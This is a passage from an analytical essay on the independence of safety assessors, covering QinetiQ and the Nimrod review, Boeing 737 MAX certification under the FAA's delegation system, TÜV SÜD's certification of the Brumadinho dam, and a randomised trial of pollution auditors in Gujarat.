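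QinetiQ asked for time to digest the report. Its chief executive stood down the next day, but a spokesman quoted in City A.M.'s *Qinetiq chief executive quits one day after critical RAF Nimrod crash report* denied any connection. As it announced in *Sir Robert Nelson to head independent review for QinetiQ* (2009), the company then appointed Sir Robert, a retired High Court judge, to investigate, suspended on full pay the two employees named in the report, and gave every airworthiness advisory project an additional reporting line. An extra reporting line helps an adviser whose manager will not listen to a concern, but it would not obviously have helped in 2004, when QinetiQ's advisers had no concern to report.

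QinetiQ asked Nelson to weigh Haddon-Cave's criticisms and to improve the company's systems so that its safety work had "the required independence and effectiveness" (GovCon Wire, 2010). In April 2010, QinetiQ's chairman accepted Nelson's main findings, including that the company had already improved substantially since 2004, and promised to appoint a Group Safety Director. The company filled the post that September (SecurityWorldMarket, *Qinetiq appoints new health, safety and environment director*, 2010). The new title of health, safety and environment director suggests a wider job than guarding the independence of advisers.

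The ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009). It agreed to create an independent Military Airworthiness Authority under a senior officer. Haddon-Cave had also proposed that the ministry bring safety cases in-house and rename them "Risk Cases". Writing them in-house reduces the influence of suppliers' fees, but the writers then share an employer with the customer, and the ministry's own team had rated H73 tolerable. The old name is still used in the British military's manual on air system safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, whose chapter on common pitfalls uses the Nimrod as its example.

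### The code of practice

The ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) has ten short requirements, each with guidance. This is version 3, which the group issued in March 2012 after checking the earlier text against Haddon-Cave's report. The first version dates from December 2008, so QinetiQ could not have broken the code in 2004. Use of the code is voluntary, but anyone who adopts it must meet the requirements. Version 3 was apparently still current in June 2016, when the ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) cited the same requirements by number.

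Under the code, assessors should declare and justify their independence in writing, for example in the assessment plan. QinetiQ could probably have written a convincing declaration, because it was a separate company from BAE Systems and the ministry already knew about the fees it paid QinetiQ and the shares it held in the company. The code also says that assessors should have defined terms of reference and make sure that everyone relevant understands their role. This rule might have done more good, because QinetiQ never clarified its role and would have had to do so to write those terms.

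Assessors should also monitor their independence continually and notify the purchaser in writing if a conflict arises. An event like the 2003 sale to Carlyle should prompt such a notice, but the purchaser was part of the ministry that had sold the shares, so it would have learned nothing new. The code does not require assessors to notify anyone else, such as the people who fly in the aircraft.

The code allows assessors to give general guidance but not specific remedies. This limit doesn't fit Nimrod well, because Haddon-Cave complained that QinetiQ advised its customer too little. An assessor can respect the limit and still be useful by advising on whether to accept a report and leaving the remedies to others. Someone following the code could have told the project team that H73 was still open, but not how to redesign the duct. This would have mattered most in the third phase, when the team,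 QinetiQ's client, took over the safety case and became one of its authors.

Under the code, assessors should be alert to time and financial pressure from the client and from their own employer. They should avoid it if they can and otherwise raise it with "the relevant management". They may also ask their professional institution for advice when their integrity is at stake. Including the employer is sensible, since QinetiQ had its own commercial reasons to keep the ministry satisfied. But the rule works only if assessors notice the pressure, which people are bad at doing, and find a manager willing to relieve it. Many of the ministry managers who could have helped were themselves working to the savings target.

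If a client rejects an assessor's judgement, the assessor must make "best endeavours" to tell the people responsible for safety what this means for the system's operation. Where appropriate, that includes the safety authority. QinetiQ had nothing to escalate because it had not formed a critical judgement.

In July 1998 an airworthiness review team reported low manning levels, declining experience and "perceived overstretch" in the Nimrod fleet. The warning reached senior people but was dismissed in the notes of a meeting two months later as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave judged the warning very prescient. Under the code, assessors should avoid subjective findings because they cannot defend them adequately. This is good advice for getting a finding past a sceptical manager, but it might have persuaded the 1998 reviewers to leave out their concerns about morale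 and overstretch, which were correct.

None of these rules deals directly with what went wrong at QinetiQ. The code does not even explicitly require assessors to read the safety case, presumably because the working group thought this was obvious. The nearest rule is that the rigour of an assessment must be in proportion to the risk. In the 2016 guidance, the group warns assessors not to take the size of that risk from the safety case itself. If a safety case contains major errors and concludes that the danger is tiny, an assessor who believes the conclusion will check it only lightly and may miss the errors.

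The assessor should instead consider the worst harm the system could do and how likely the safety case is to contain serious mistakes. The group says a developer's long experience with similar systems may lead to complacency. By this reasoning, the Nimrod's 30 years of successful flying were a reason to examine its safety case more closely.

Much of the Nimrod failure lay with the customer, whom the code does not bind. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Assessors* (2015) covers the customer's conduct. A customer may not make payment depend on accepting the assessor's conclusions, and may not penalise an assessor, openly or otherwise, for taking a concern to higher management. The supplier should try to keep the same assessor throughout, which might have prevented QinetiQ from sending a poorly prepared person to the handover. Under the 2016 guidance,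 the customer may comment on a draft report but may not veto it or demand changes. Even with all of these terms in the contract, the customer is free to hire a friendlier assessor next time.

### Delay

The code's planning requirement obliges assessors to deliver on time and in a way that "minimises disruption or delay to the client project or programme". Only the accompanying guidance adds that this should not be at the expense of an adequate assessment, though a separate requirement to seek due priority for safety supports that qualification. A project manager can still quote a mandatory rule to an assessor who wants more time.

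The working group mostly tries to prevent the clash by planning. Its 2016 guidance suggests setting dates for the client to hand over documents, allowing for delays in the client's programme, and warning the developers early of possible problems. The procurement guidance adds that clients should accept some delay as unavoidable, for instance when the schedule leaves too little time for an adequate assessment before a decision.

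These measures would avoid many disputes, but they do not settle what an assessor should do if the work is unfinished at the deadline. Under the code, assessors should report a shortage of time or staff as soon as possible and keep the assessment adequate, but the code has no instruction to withhold a signature. An assessor could still state in writing what they had examined and decline to give an opinion on the rest, which in 2004 would have required QinetiQ to admit that it had not read BAE's reports.

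## The Boeing 737 MAX: certifying engineers employed by the manufacturer

Some of the engineers who certified the Boeing 737 MAX on the US government's behalf examined it closely, unlike QinetiQ, which missed the Nimrod's fire hazard without reading the reports. In 2015 and 2016 they asked colleagues about weaknesses that later contributed to two crashes, but the government did not hear about their questions. Boeing employed these engineers and decided their pay and promotion.

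The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, certified the MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that Boeing had added because the new model's larger engines made the plane less stable in some conditions. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

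Much of the evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and were arguing for stricter oversight, but they had about 600,000 pages of records and often quote Boeing's own emails.

### How the FAA delegates certification

A manufacturer must show that a new aircraft meets the safety rules, and someone acting for the government must confirm that it does. US law lets the FAA delegate this confirmation to qualified people outside the agency. Since 2009 Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a unit of its own employees does much of the work. The FAA called these certifiers "authorized representatives" during the MAX programme and now calls them "unit members". Boeing had about 1,500 of them in 2019.

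For each new aircraft, the FAA decides which certification tasks to keep and which to delegate. On a delegated task, Boeing's engineers produce the analysis and tests, and a certifier checks the results against the rules and approves them for the FAA. The agency then reviews the certifiers' work, concentrating on the riskier parts, and issues the certificate. The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk designs and keep anything new or critical to safety. On the MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work included safety documents on MCAS that the FAA had at first kept.

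Boeing chose its certifiers with little involvement from the FAA, and it paid and supervised them. Under the FAA's rules, a certifier doing a delegated task is legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it. But the same person may also work as an ordinary Boeing engineer, and gets one salary for both roles.

Under an older system, the FAA appointed "designated engineering representatives", who were in regular touch with a contact at the agency. Many also worked for manufacturers, so their pay created a similar conflict of interest. But a former Boeing engineer who had served under both systems told the Seattle Times that under the old one, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't make the decisions the FAA would have made. The engineer thought this check had disappeared.

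Under the ODA, certifiers' questions went through Boeing managers and advisers, partly to limit how many reached FAA experts. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, concluded that these layers prevented certifiers from raising concerns freely. The FAA could remove a certifier for poor work but rarely did, and one case under the older system took more than three years. A Boeing manager could affect a certifier's career at the next annual review.

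The FAA's Boeing office had 24 engineers, only six of them senior. There were more than 60 Boeing certifiers for each FAA engineer. Unions representing FAA staff warned in February 2017 that the office was busy meeting Boeing's certification needs and put few resources into oversight. They also objected to a plan to rely more on audits after certification, because an unsafe design might already be carrying passengers by then.

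### Schedule and cost

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to mark milestones such as the first flight, and the head of the programme told investigators it was an "excitement generator". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the tests that check whether changes to the aircraft's electronics have broken something that used to work. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight test support and 8,000 hours in an engineering simulator.

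Some of the incentives were personal. After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule. In March of that year, Teal and the head of the programme approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. The House committee found that Teal had not fully understood the system. The certifying engineers, who did not include Teal, worked on a programme whose managers had personal reasons to keep it on schedule.

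Boeing also wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the new aircraft without simulator training. In 2013 an engineer asked for a computed airspeed reading to compare with the measured one, a feature the larger 787 already had. Managers refused because of the cost and because the feature might have required simulator training. The same concern gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as a minor change, since regulators examine a new function more closely and are more likely to require training for it.

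### What the certifiers knew

In June 2013, Boeing staff warned in meeting minutes that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. A certifier agreed. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the team had simply decided to keep using the name MCAS, but the committee noted that this reply omitted the part of the record about outsiders. This is the report's clearest example of a certifier going along with a decision that Boeing had made for commercial reasons.

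In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The committee found that four certifiers knew about the test, but it found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. No rule specifically required them to do so.

In December 2015, a certifier asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. The aircraft has two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The certifier's colleagues largely dismissed the question, and Boeing delivered the aircraft with that design.

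In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft's trim, a certifier asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing found no "real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

A certifier also knew in 2017 that an alert did not work on most of the aircraft Boeing was delivering, and did not tell the FAA. The alert was meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. It was not classed as critical to safety, but it was part of the design the FAA had approved.

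The committee concedes that not all of these certifiers broke a rule, but says they took too narrow a view of compliance. The episodes also don't show that anyone kept quiet to protect their pay or promotion. The certifiers who asked about MCAS in 2015 and 2016 may have believed their colleagues. To press the matter, they would have had to go over those colleagues' heads, which they had no obligation to do, and they had no easy way to reach the FAA. Saying nothing was therefore easier, even without threats from the company.

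Some FAA test pilots knew about the 2016 redesign of MCAS but did not tell the agency's other offices. Hours after Teal approved the redesign, Boeing asked a different FAA office for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. That office agreed and did not learn about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until that crash.

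### The survey of certifiers

The FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2015) with Boeing resolved 13 enforcement cases. According to the House committee, the FAA's investigations had found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing the company instead. Boeing agreed that the two most senior people in its ODA would not advocate for the company, but the committee mentions no such promise for the other certifiers.

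In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its certifiers about undue pressure, and more than 520 replied. Thirty-nine percent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and four in five of that group had perceived it more than once. In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules, and confusion between the roles of certifier and company expert. Twenty-nine percent of respondents were worried about the consequences of reporting pressure. Boeing did not give the survey to the committee, which got it from a whistleblower.

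These percentages describe only the people who replied. If the unit had about 1,500 members in 2016, as it did three years later, roughly a third of them took part, and just over 200 reported pressure. The share for the whole unit could then be from 14 percent, if none of the others had felt pressure, to 79 percent, if all of them had. People with a complaint may have been more willing to answer, and people who feared retaliation less willing. "Potential undue pressure" could also mean anything from an awkward question to a threat. Even 14 percent is high for people who acted for the government, but the survey does not show whether the pressure changed any decision.

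Bloomberg, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the survey covered several airliners. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the MAX in particular, but it suggests that the problem was not limited to one programme.

At a hearing in October 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97 percent of respondents understood the process for reporting pressure. According to *From WSJ*, a forum copy of the Wall Street Journal article, more than 80 percent were also confident that Boeing had procedures for dealing with it. If 29 percent feared the consequences of reporting, at least 9 percent must have been in both groups. Certifiers can know how to complain about a manager and still expect the complaint to hurt their next performance review.

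The presentation of the results also acknowledged that "conflict can occur" when Boeing asks employees to develop a technical proposal and then approve it. UL 4600 forbids this arrangement.

### The 2020 Act

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Under the Act, manufacturers can still choose new certifiers, but since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve each one. The Act also requires the FAA to assign advisers to certifiers, and neither the agency nor the manufacturer may stop certifiers from speaking directly to FAA staff. Certifiers at Boeing with questions like those of 2015 and 2016 can now ask someone outside the company.

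The Act made it illegal for a supervisor at a maker of large airliners to interfere with a certifier's work, for example through threats or harassment, and the FAA can fine a supervisor who does. It also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees and barred the FAA from basing its own employees' bonuses on meeting certification deadlines.

Other provisions respond more directly to MCAS. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without the pilot's command. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates certain decisions. That check would cover an assumption that pilots respond within four seconds, and it does not depend on a certifier being willing to speak up.

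The legal protection works best against open interference, because there may be a witness or an email to prove a threat. But the Act leaves certifiers' pay and promotion to the company. It is harder to prove that a certifier got a smaller raise because of an unwelcome finding, since a manager can nearly always give another reason.

The reforms also depended on the FAA, which was short of engineers. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021), published two months after the Act passed, reported the inspector general's finding that the FAA still lacked thorough oversight of Boeing's certifiers. The FAA agreed to all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations.

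### Pay and furlough ranking

The Act also required an expert panel to examine the FAA's delegation of authority to Boeing. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, appeared in February 2024. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, read over 4,000 pages of company documents and analysed seven surveys.

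By then, Boeing had separated the management of its certifiers from the design engineers and business units, in 2021, and appointed an ombudsperson for certifiers, in 2022. The panel found that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that opportunities for retaliation remained, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking". A furlough is a period of unpaid leave that the company imposes, so the ranking affects who loses income when work is short.

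Part of the explanation is an annual audit of how well each engineer does the delegated work. The engineer's company supervisor takes part in the audit and also has authority over the engineer's pay and career path. An engineer who rejects a design that the supervisor wants approved may therefore get both a poor assessment and a small raise. The panel asked Boeing and the FAA to consider removing people outside the ODA from the audit, which would help, although Boeing would still employ everyone still involved in it.

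Some engineers rarely dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures also still described the old structure.

| | Before the ODA | During the MAX programme | After the 2020 Act and Boeing's reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints certifiers | The FAA | Boeing | Boeing, with the FAA's approval |
| Who pays them | Their employer or client | Boeing | Boeing |
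| Who supervises them at work | Their employer, if they have one | Boeing managers | A separate part of Boeing, though some still report to old supervisors |
| How they reach the FAA | Through their own contact there | Mostly through Boeing managers and advisers | Directly, or through an FAA adviser |

Some certifiers said that after they raised a concern, their managers behaved differently towards them or gave them new assignments they had not asked for. The panel also mentioned limited career growth as a possible consequence of decisions the company disliked. These are small acts, and a manager could present each as ordinary business.

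The panel's evidence shows how retaliation can happen but not how often it does. The panel's analysis was mostly qualitative, and Boeing gave the panel no measurements of whether the reforms were working. Some interviewees said company lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

Some Boeing employees also hesitated to report safety concerns for fear of retaliation. Many did not trust the anonymity of Speak Up, the company's reporting system, and preferred to tell their managers. But managers who decided on promotions and discipline might also have to investigate safety reports from their own part of the company.

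Executives' bonuses gave them only a small direct incentive to put safety first. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4 percent of the company's annual incentive award for 2022. The figure excludes assessments of individual executives, which could also cover safety.

One of the panel's recommendations conflicts with the House committee's hope that certifiers would volunteer more information to the FAA about Boeing. The panel found that FAA staff sometimes asked certifiers about matters beyond their delegated work, such as suppliers, and told the agency to stop pressing them for such information. This protects certifiers from having to inform on their employer. But a certifier who answers only for delegated tasks might fail to report something important that nobody has asked about, as happened with the ten-second test.

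### From 2024 to 2026

The FAA said in a September 2024 statement that it agreed with all 53 recommendations in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) and was tracking the completion of each one. Of these recommendations, 44 were for Boeing alone. In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's delegation for another three years.

The FAA has also proposed fines for putting pressure on certifiers. In August 2020, Shepardson reported for Reuters that it had proposed a fine of $1.25 million. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for a range of violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a certifier to sign off a 737 MAX that the certifier had found did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The alleged pressure came after the 2020 Act and Boeing's reorganisation,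 so neither had ended the problem. But the certifier had still reached an unwelcome finding, and the FAA learned about it.

The fines were small compared with the price of an aircraft. In 2011 Lion Air ordered 230 aircraft for $22 billion, or about $96 million each. The 2020 fine was a little over 1 percent of that price and the 2025 fines were about 3 percent, so the money alone was a weak deterrent for the company. The Act allows fines on individual supervisors, which might be a stronger deterrent.

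Recent surveys of Boeing's whole workforce found poor morale, followed by improvement. AirlineGeeks' *Boeing Tries Culture Shift After Worker Survey Shows Morale Issues* (2025) reported that the share of employees who were proud to work for the company had fallen from 91 to 67 percent. According to Airways, the results also showed that only 42 percent had confidence in senior leaders and that employees found it difficult to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) announced that answers to every question had improved in a follow-up survey in November 2025, nine months after the first.

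This is encouraging, but Boeing ran the survey and chose how to present it. Certifiers are also a small part of the workforce, so general morale could improve while their position stayed the same. Repeating the 2016 questions with certifiers and publishing the response rate would be a better test of the reforms.

### The case for delegation

Aviation regulators around the world delegate certification work because manufacturers' engineers know their products best and regulators could not do it all themselves. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Boeing's chief engineer on the 787 said that certifying the aircraft took 200,000 hours. At 2,000 hours a year each, the 24 engineers in the FAA's Boeing office would have needed more than four years for the 787 alone, and they were responsible for four other families of aircraft.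 To take back all of this work, the FAA would need many more engineers, and it would have to recruit some of them from the companies it regulates.

The MAX case partly supports the argument from expertise. Boeing's certifiers asked the right questions about MCAS's single sensor and repeated activation, and an outsider might have taken months to learn enough to ask them. But the FAA did not benefit from this expertise because the questions never reached it. Delegation also left the FAA's own engineers too little involved to judge MCAS themselves. The committee thought these engineers would probably have noticed the danger if they had known the details.

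Supporters of delegation can also point out that US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, after decades in which the FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees. This is good evidence that delegation can work. It is weaker evidence for the ODA, which was fully in place only from 2009, because many of the aircraft in service during those years had presumably been certified under the older system. After 2009, the FAA had to ground both the 787, because of battery fires, and the MAX. The committee does not blame the ODA for every fault in these aircraft, and two models are too few for a proper comparison.

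Using only government employees, who receive no salary from Boeing, would not remove the pressure either. The FAA surveyed the staff of its aviation safety organisation in 2019 and 2020, and about a quarter replied. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56 percent of respondents thought external pressure, for example from industry, interfered with safety decisions. FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's protection against lightning. The expert panel later heard that managers had made agreements with Boeing, overruling both certifiers and FAA staff without consulting them.

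The record therefore counts more against how the FAA set up Boeing's delegation than against using company engineers in general. The older system also relied on company engineers, but the FAA chose them and talked to them regularly. The 2020 Act partly restored those conditions, though how much difference they make is uncertain. The evidence that certifiers were more independent before the ODA comes mostly from the recollections of people who worked under both systems, and there is no comparable earlier survey to set against the 2016 one.

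## Who chooses and pays the assessor: the Brumadinho dam and a trial in Gujarat

An outside firm can lose the company as a client, although, unlike Boeing's certifiers, it does not work under the company's managers. In 2018 a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, the German firm that later audited Waymo's safety case programme, certified that a dam near the town of Brumadinho was stable. The dam belonged to the mining company Vale and held back tailings, the wet waste from processing iron ore. It collapsed a few months later, at about 12:28 p.m. on 25 January 2019 (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*, 2019). The mud crushed a dining hall at the mine. Estado de Minas reports 270 deaths in *Ex-presidente da Vale volta a ser réu em ações pelo desastre* (2026). The association of victims' families counts 272, because two of the women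 who died were pregnant.

### How the dam passed

The main danger was liquefaction, in which waterlogged tailings suddenly lose their strength and flow. A dam's factor of safety is the strength of its material divided by the strength needed to hold the slope in place, so at 1.0 the slope is about to fail. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated 1.09 for undrained conditions, in which water cannot escape from the tailings fast enough to relieve the pressure. The usual minimum for such an analysis is 1.3. A dam at 1.09 can lose only 8 percent of its strength before it slides, compared with 23 percent at 1.3.

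Even the 1.09 was doubtful because, according to World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019), the calculation depended on unreliable water pressure readings. None of the inclinometers, which detect tilting, had been installed correctly, and nobody had studied what might trigger liquefaction. The analysis also implied that if the tailings liquefied, the entire dam would fail at once.

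The engineers knew that the result was bad. Hill (2019), in the BBC report *How German firm approved Brazil dam before it burst*, quoted emails that investigators had seized from TÜV SÜD's staff in Brazil. On 13 May 2018, one employee wrote of the liquefaction studies that "everything points that it won't pass". An email two days later described the firm's position as very vulnerable. One engineer also predicted that Vale would put heavy pressure on the firm and ask whether it was going to sign.

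TÜV SÜD signed the dam's stability certificate. Its engineers had settled on a minimum safety factor of 1.05, and the dam's was slightly higher, at 1.09. In November, after the certificate was issued, a member of staff wrote that "this dam has a liquefaction problem."

According to the Brazilian prosecutors who brought charges in 2020, Vale had already received a less favourable opinion from Potamos, an engineering consultancy that had calculated a safety factor of about 1.06 in 2017 and insisted on the minimum of 1.3. Vale then gave the stability review to TÜV SÜD. Another firm, Tractebel, declined to sign the stability declaration due in September 2018, and TÜV SÜD signed that one as well.

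Assessor shopping means choosing an assessor for the finding it is likely to give. A client can do this without finding a firm that will falsify a calculation. Potamos and TÜV SÜD calculated almost the same factor of safety, and Potamos's 1.06 would also have passed a threshold of 1.05. The firms differed over how much margin was enough, and an outsider would find that kind of judgement the hardest to call dishonest.

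Prosecutors also alleged that Vale executives had told a TÜV SÜD engineer to sign or risk losing the contract, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil prosecutor arrests employees of Vale*. The prosecutors said Vale gave more work to firms that certified its dams and dropped those that did not. TÜV SÜD as a whole could easily have survived losing one mining client, but its Brazilian office, where the engineers who had to sign worked, presumably had more at stake.

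The engineers disclosed some of their worries. In a version of their report last updated in August 2018, they pointed out cracks in the drainage channels and recommended a new system for detecting tiny movements in the soil, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported. But they put these concerns in a list of recommendations and still concluded that the dam met the minimum legal requirements, so a manager who read only the conclusion would have missed them.

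Two days after the Brumadinho dam collapsed, TÜV SÜD employees discussed three other dams they had certified. One told a manager "Don't worry", because the collapse had affected all three. The BBC took this to mean that nobody could now check the work.

### The companies' defence and the courts

TÜV SÜD said that the declaration it sent to Vale described the dam's condition at that time and came with a very comprehensive report. The company has also maintained that its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. This may be a good legal defence, since the law set no limit for the firm to break, but it is a weaker defence of the assessment. An assessor also has to judge whether the requirements are adequate, and the engineers' emails suggest that they doubted this dam's safety.

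Vale's finance chief said senior managers had never seen internal documents from October 2018 that put the dam's chance of failure at twice the limit in company guidelines (Insurance Journal, February 2019). If so, the managers who could have closed the mine had the outside assessor's certificate but had not seen the company's own warning.

In April 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) sued Vale for misleading investors, alleging that the company had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates since 2016. Vale denied the allegations (Insurance Journal, *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims*, 2022). It later settled for $56 million without admitting or denying the charges (Claims Journal, *Brazilian Miner Vale to Pay $56 Million*, 2023). The SEC had estimated that Vale's market value fell by more than $4 billion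 after the collapse, so the settlement was less than 1.5 percent of shareholders' losses.

The criminal trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD employees began in Brazil in February 2026. In June, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice reopened the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fábio Schvartsman, on charges of aggravated homicide and environmental crimes. According to Estado de Minas, a majority of the judges found enough evidence for the case to proceed, which is a much lower standard than proof of guilt.

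About 1,500 claimants are also suing TÜV SÜD in a civil court in Munich for more than €600 million. They argue that if the firm had refused to certify the dam, the authorities would have evacuated nearby communities and workers would have stayed out of the mine. The court began hearing engineers as witnesses on 2 December 2026. *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien* (Knauth, 2026) reports that the first witness, a Brazilian, said colleagues had seen a German engineer at TÜV SÜD as a kind of superior. The claimants' lawyer says the Brazilian staff took their doubts to this engineer and that the decision to certify the dam came immediately afterwards. If the court accepts this account, some of the pressure to sign came from inside the assessor's company.

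Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager for negligent homicide since 2019 but have not brought charges. They have until January 2029 to do so, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a press release from ECCHR, a human rights group that supported the criminal complaint. Almost eight years after the collapse, the main cases are still unresolved, so the threat of a lawsuit was distant, as Moore and colleagues would have expected.

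### The Gujarat trial

One disaster cannot show what the same engineers would have concluded if someone else had hired them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on a similar question in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

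The High Court of Gujarat set up this system with several safeguards. An audit firm may work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a team may audit at most 15 plants a year. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, and the regulator can revoke it for inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, but doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

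The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 continued under the old one. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 233 plants an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited this class of plant, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.

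In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they calculated

error = (auditor's reading − re-check reading) / standard deviation of the re-check readings.

They averaged the errors for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the re-checks on average, and a negative score meant the auditor had made the plants look cleaner than they were. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Because the score covered all of an auditor's re-checked readings, an auditor who fell from the top half to the bottom quarter lost 17,500 rupees on every audit. Over ten audits, that came to 175,000 rupees, about seven times the average price of a report under the old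 system.

The researchers also had some plants under the old system re-checked without warning the auditors. These auditors had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit 29 percent of the time. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, presumably because much lower ones would have attracted more attention. TÜV SÜD's minimum of 1.05 resembles this pattern, since it was just low enough for the dam to pass.

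The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, leaving a rate of roughly 6 percent. It also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions in both groups and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Their owners risked the most from an honest audit, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit. Accurate audits would probably have had less effect if the regulator had never acted on high readings.

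Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm reported more honestly at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid it than at plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

This misreporting is cruder than the "moral seduction" that Moore and colleagues described, because an auditor who invents a reading does so knowingly. New incentives may do less to correct an assessor who sincerely believes a weak argument. But TÜV SÜD's emails suggest that its engineers also knew what they were signing, so the Gujarat results may be a better guide to Brumadinho than the laboratory experiments on unconscious bias.

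### Which part of the package worked

The trial tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed or whether random assignment would work alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor the plant did not choose can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements. If the plant still picks the auditor, re-checks alone give only a weak incentive to report accurately, because a reputation for leniency brings in business. An assigned auditor whose fee is below the cost of the work has a reason to skip some of it.

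The higher fee probably did little by itself. Auditors under the new system received 21,000 rupees more per audit, but the researchers estimated that taking the measurements cost an extra 26,000. An honest auditor therefore earned about 5,000 rupees less, on average, than one who had skipped the measurements under the old system. Without re-checks, the higher fee would have made cheating more profitable, because a dishonest auditor could have kept the whole increase.

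The researchers think accuracy pay improved reporting further in the second year, but they did not assign it at random. All the auditors under the new system became eligible at the same time, so experience or a change in the mix of firms could explain part of the improvement.

The trial also left some problems unsolved. Auditors still scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls harder on the day. About three in ten plants filed no audit report, and the new system did not significantly change that share.

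In a second trial, run at the same time and published in 2018, the same researchers doubled the rate of government inspections at some of the plants. Compliance rose only slightly, so inspecting more often seems to have achieved less than changing whom the auditors worked for. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, but that did not replicate the trial, which appears not to have been fully repeated in another country or industry. Duflo and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply elsewhere.

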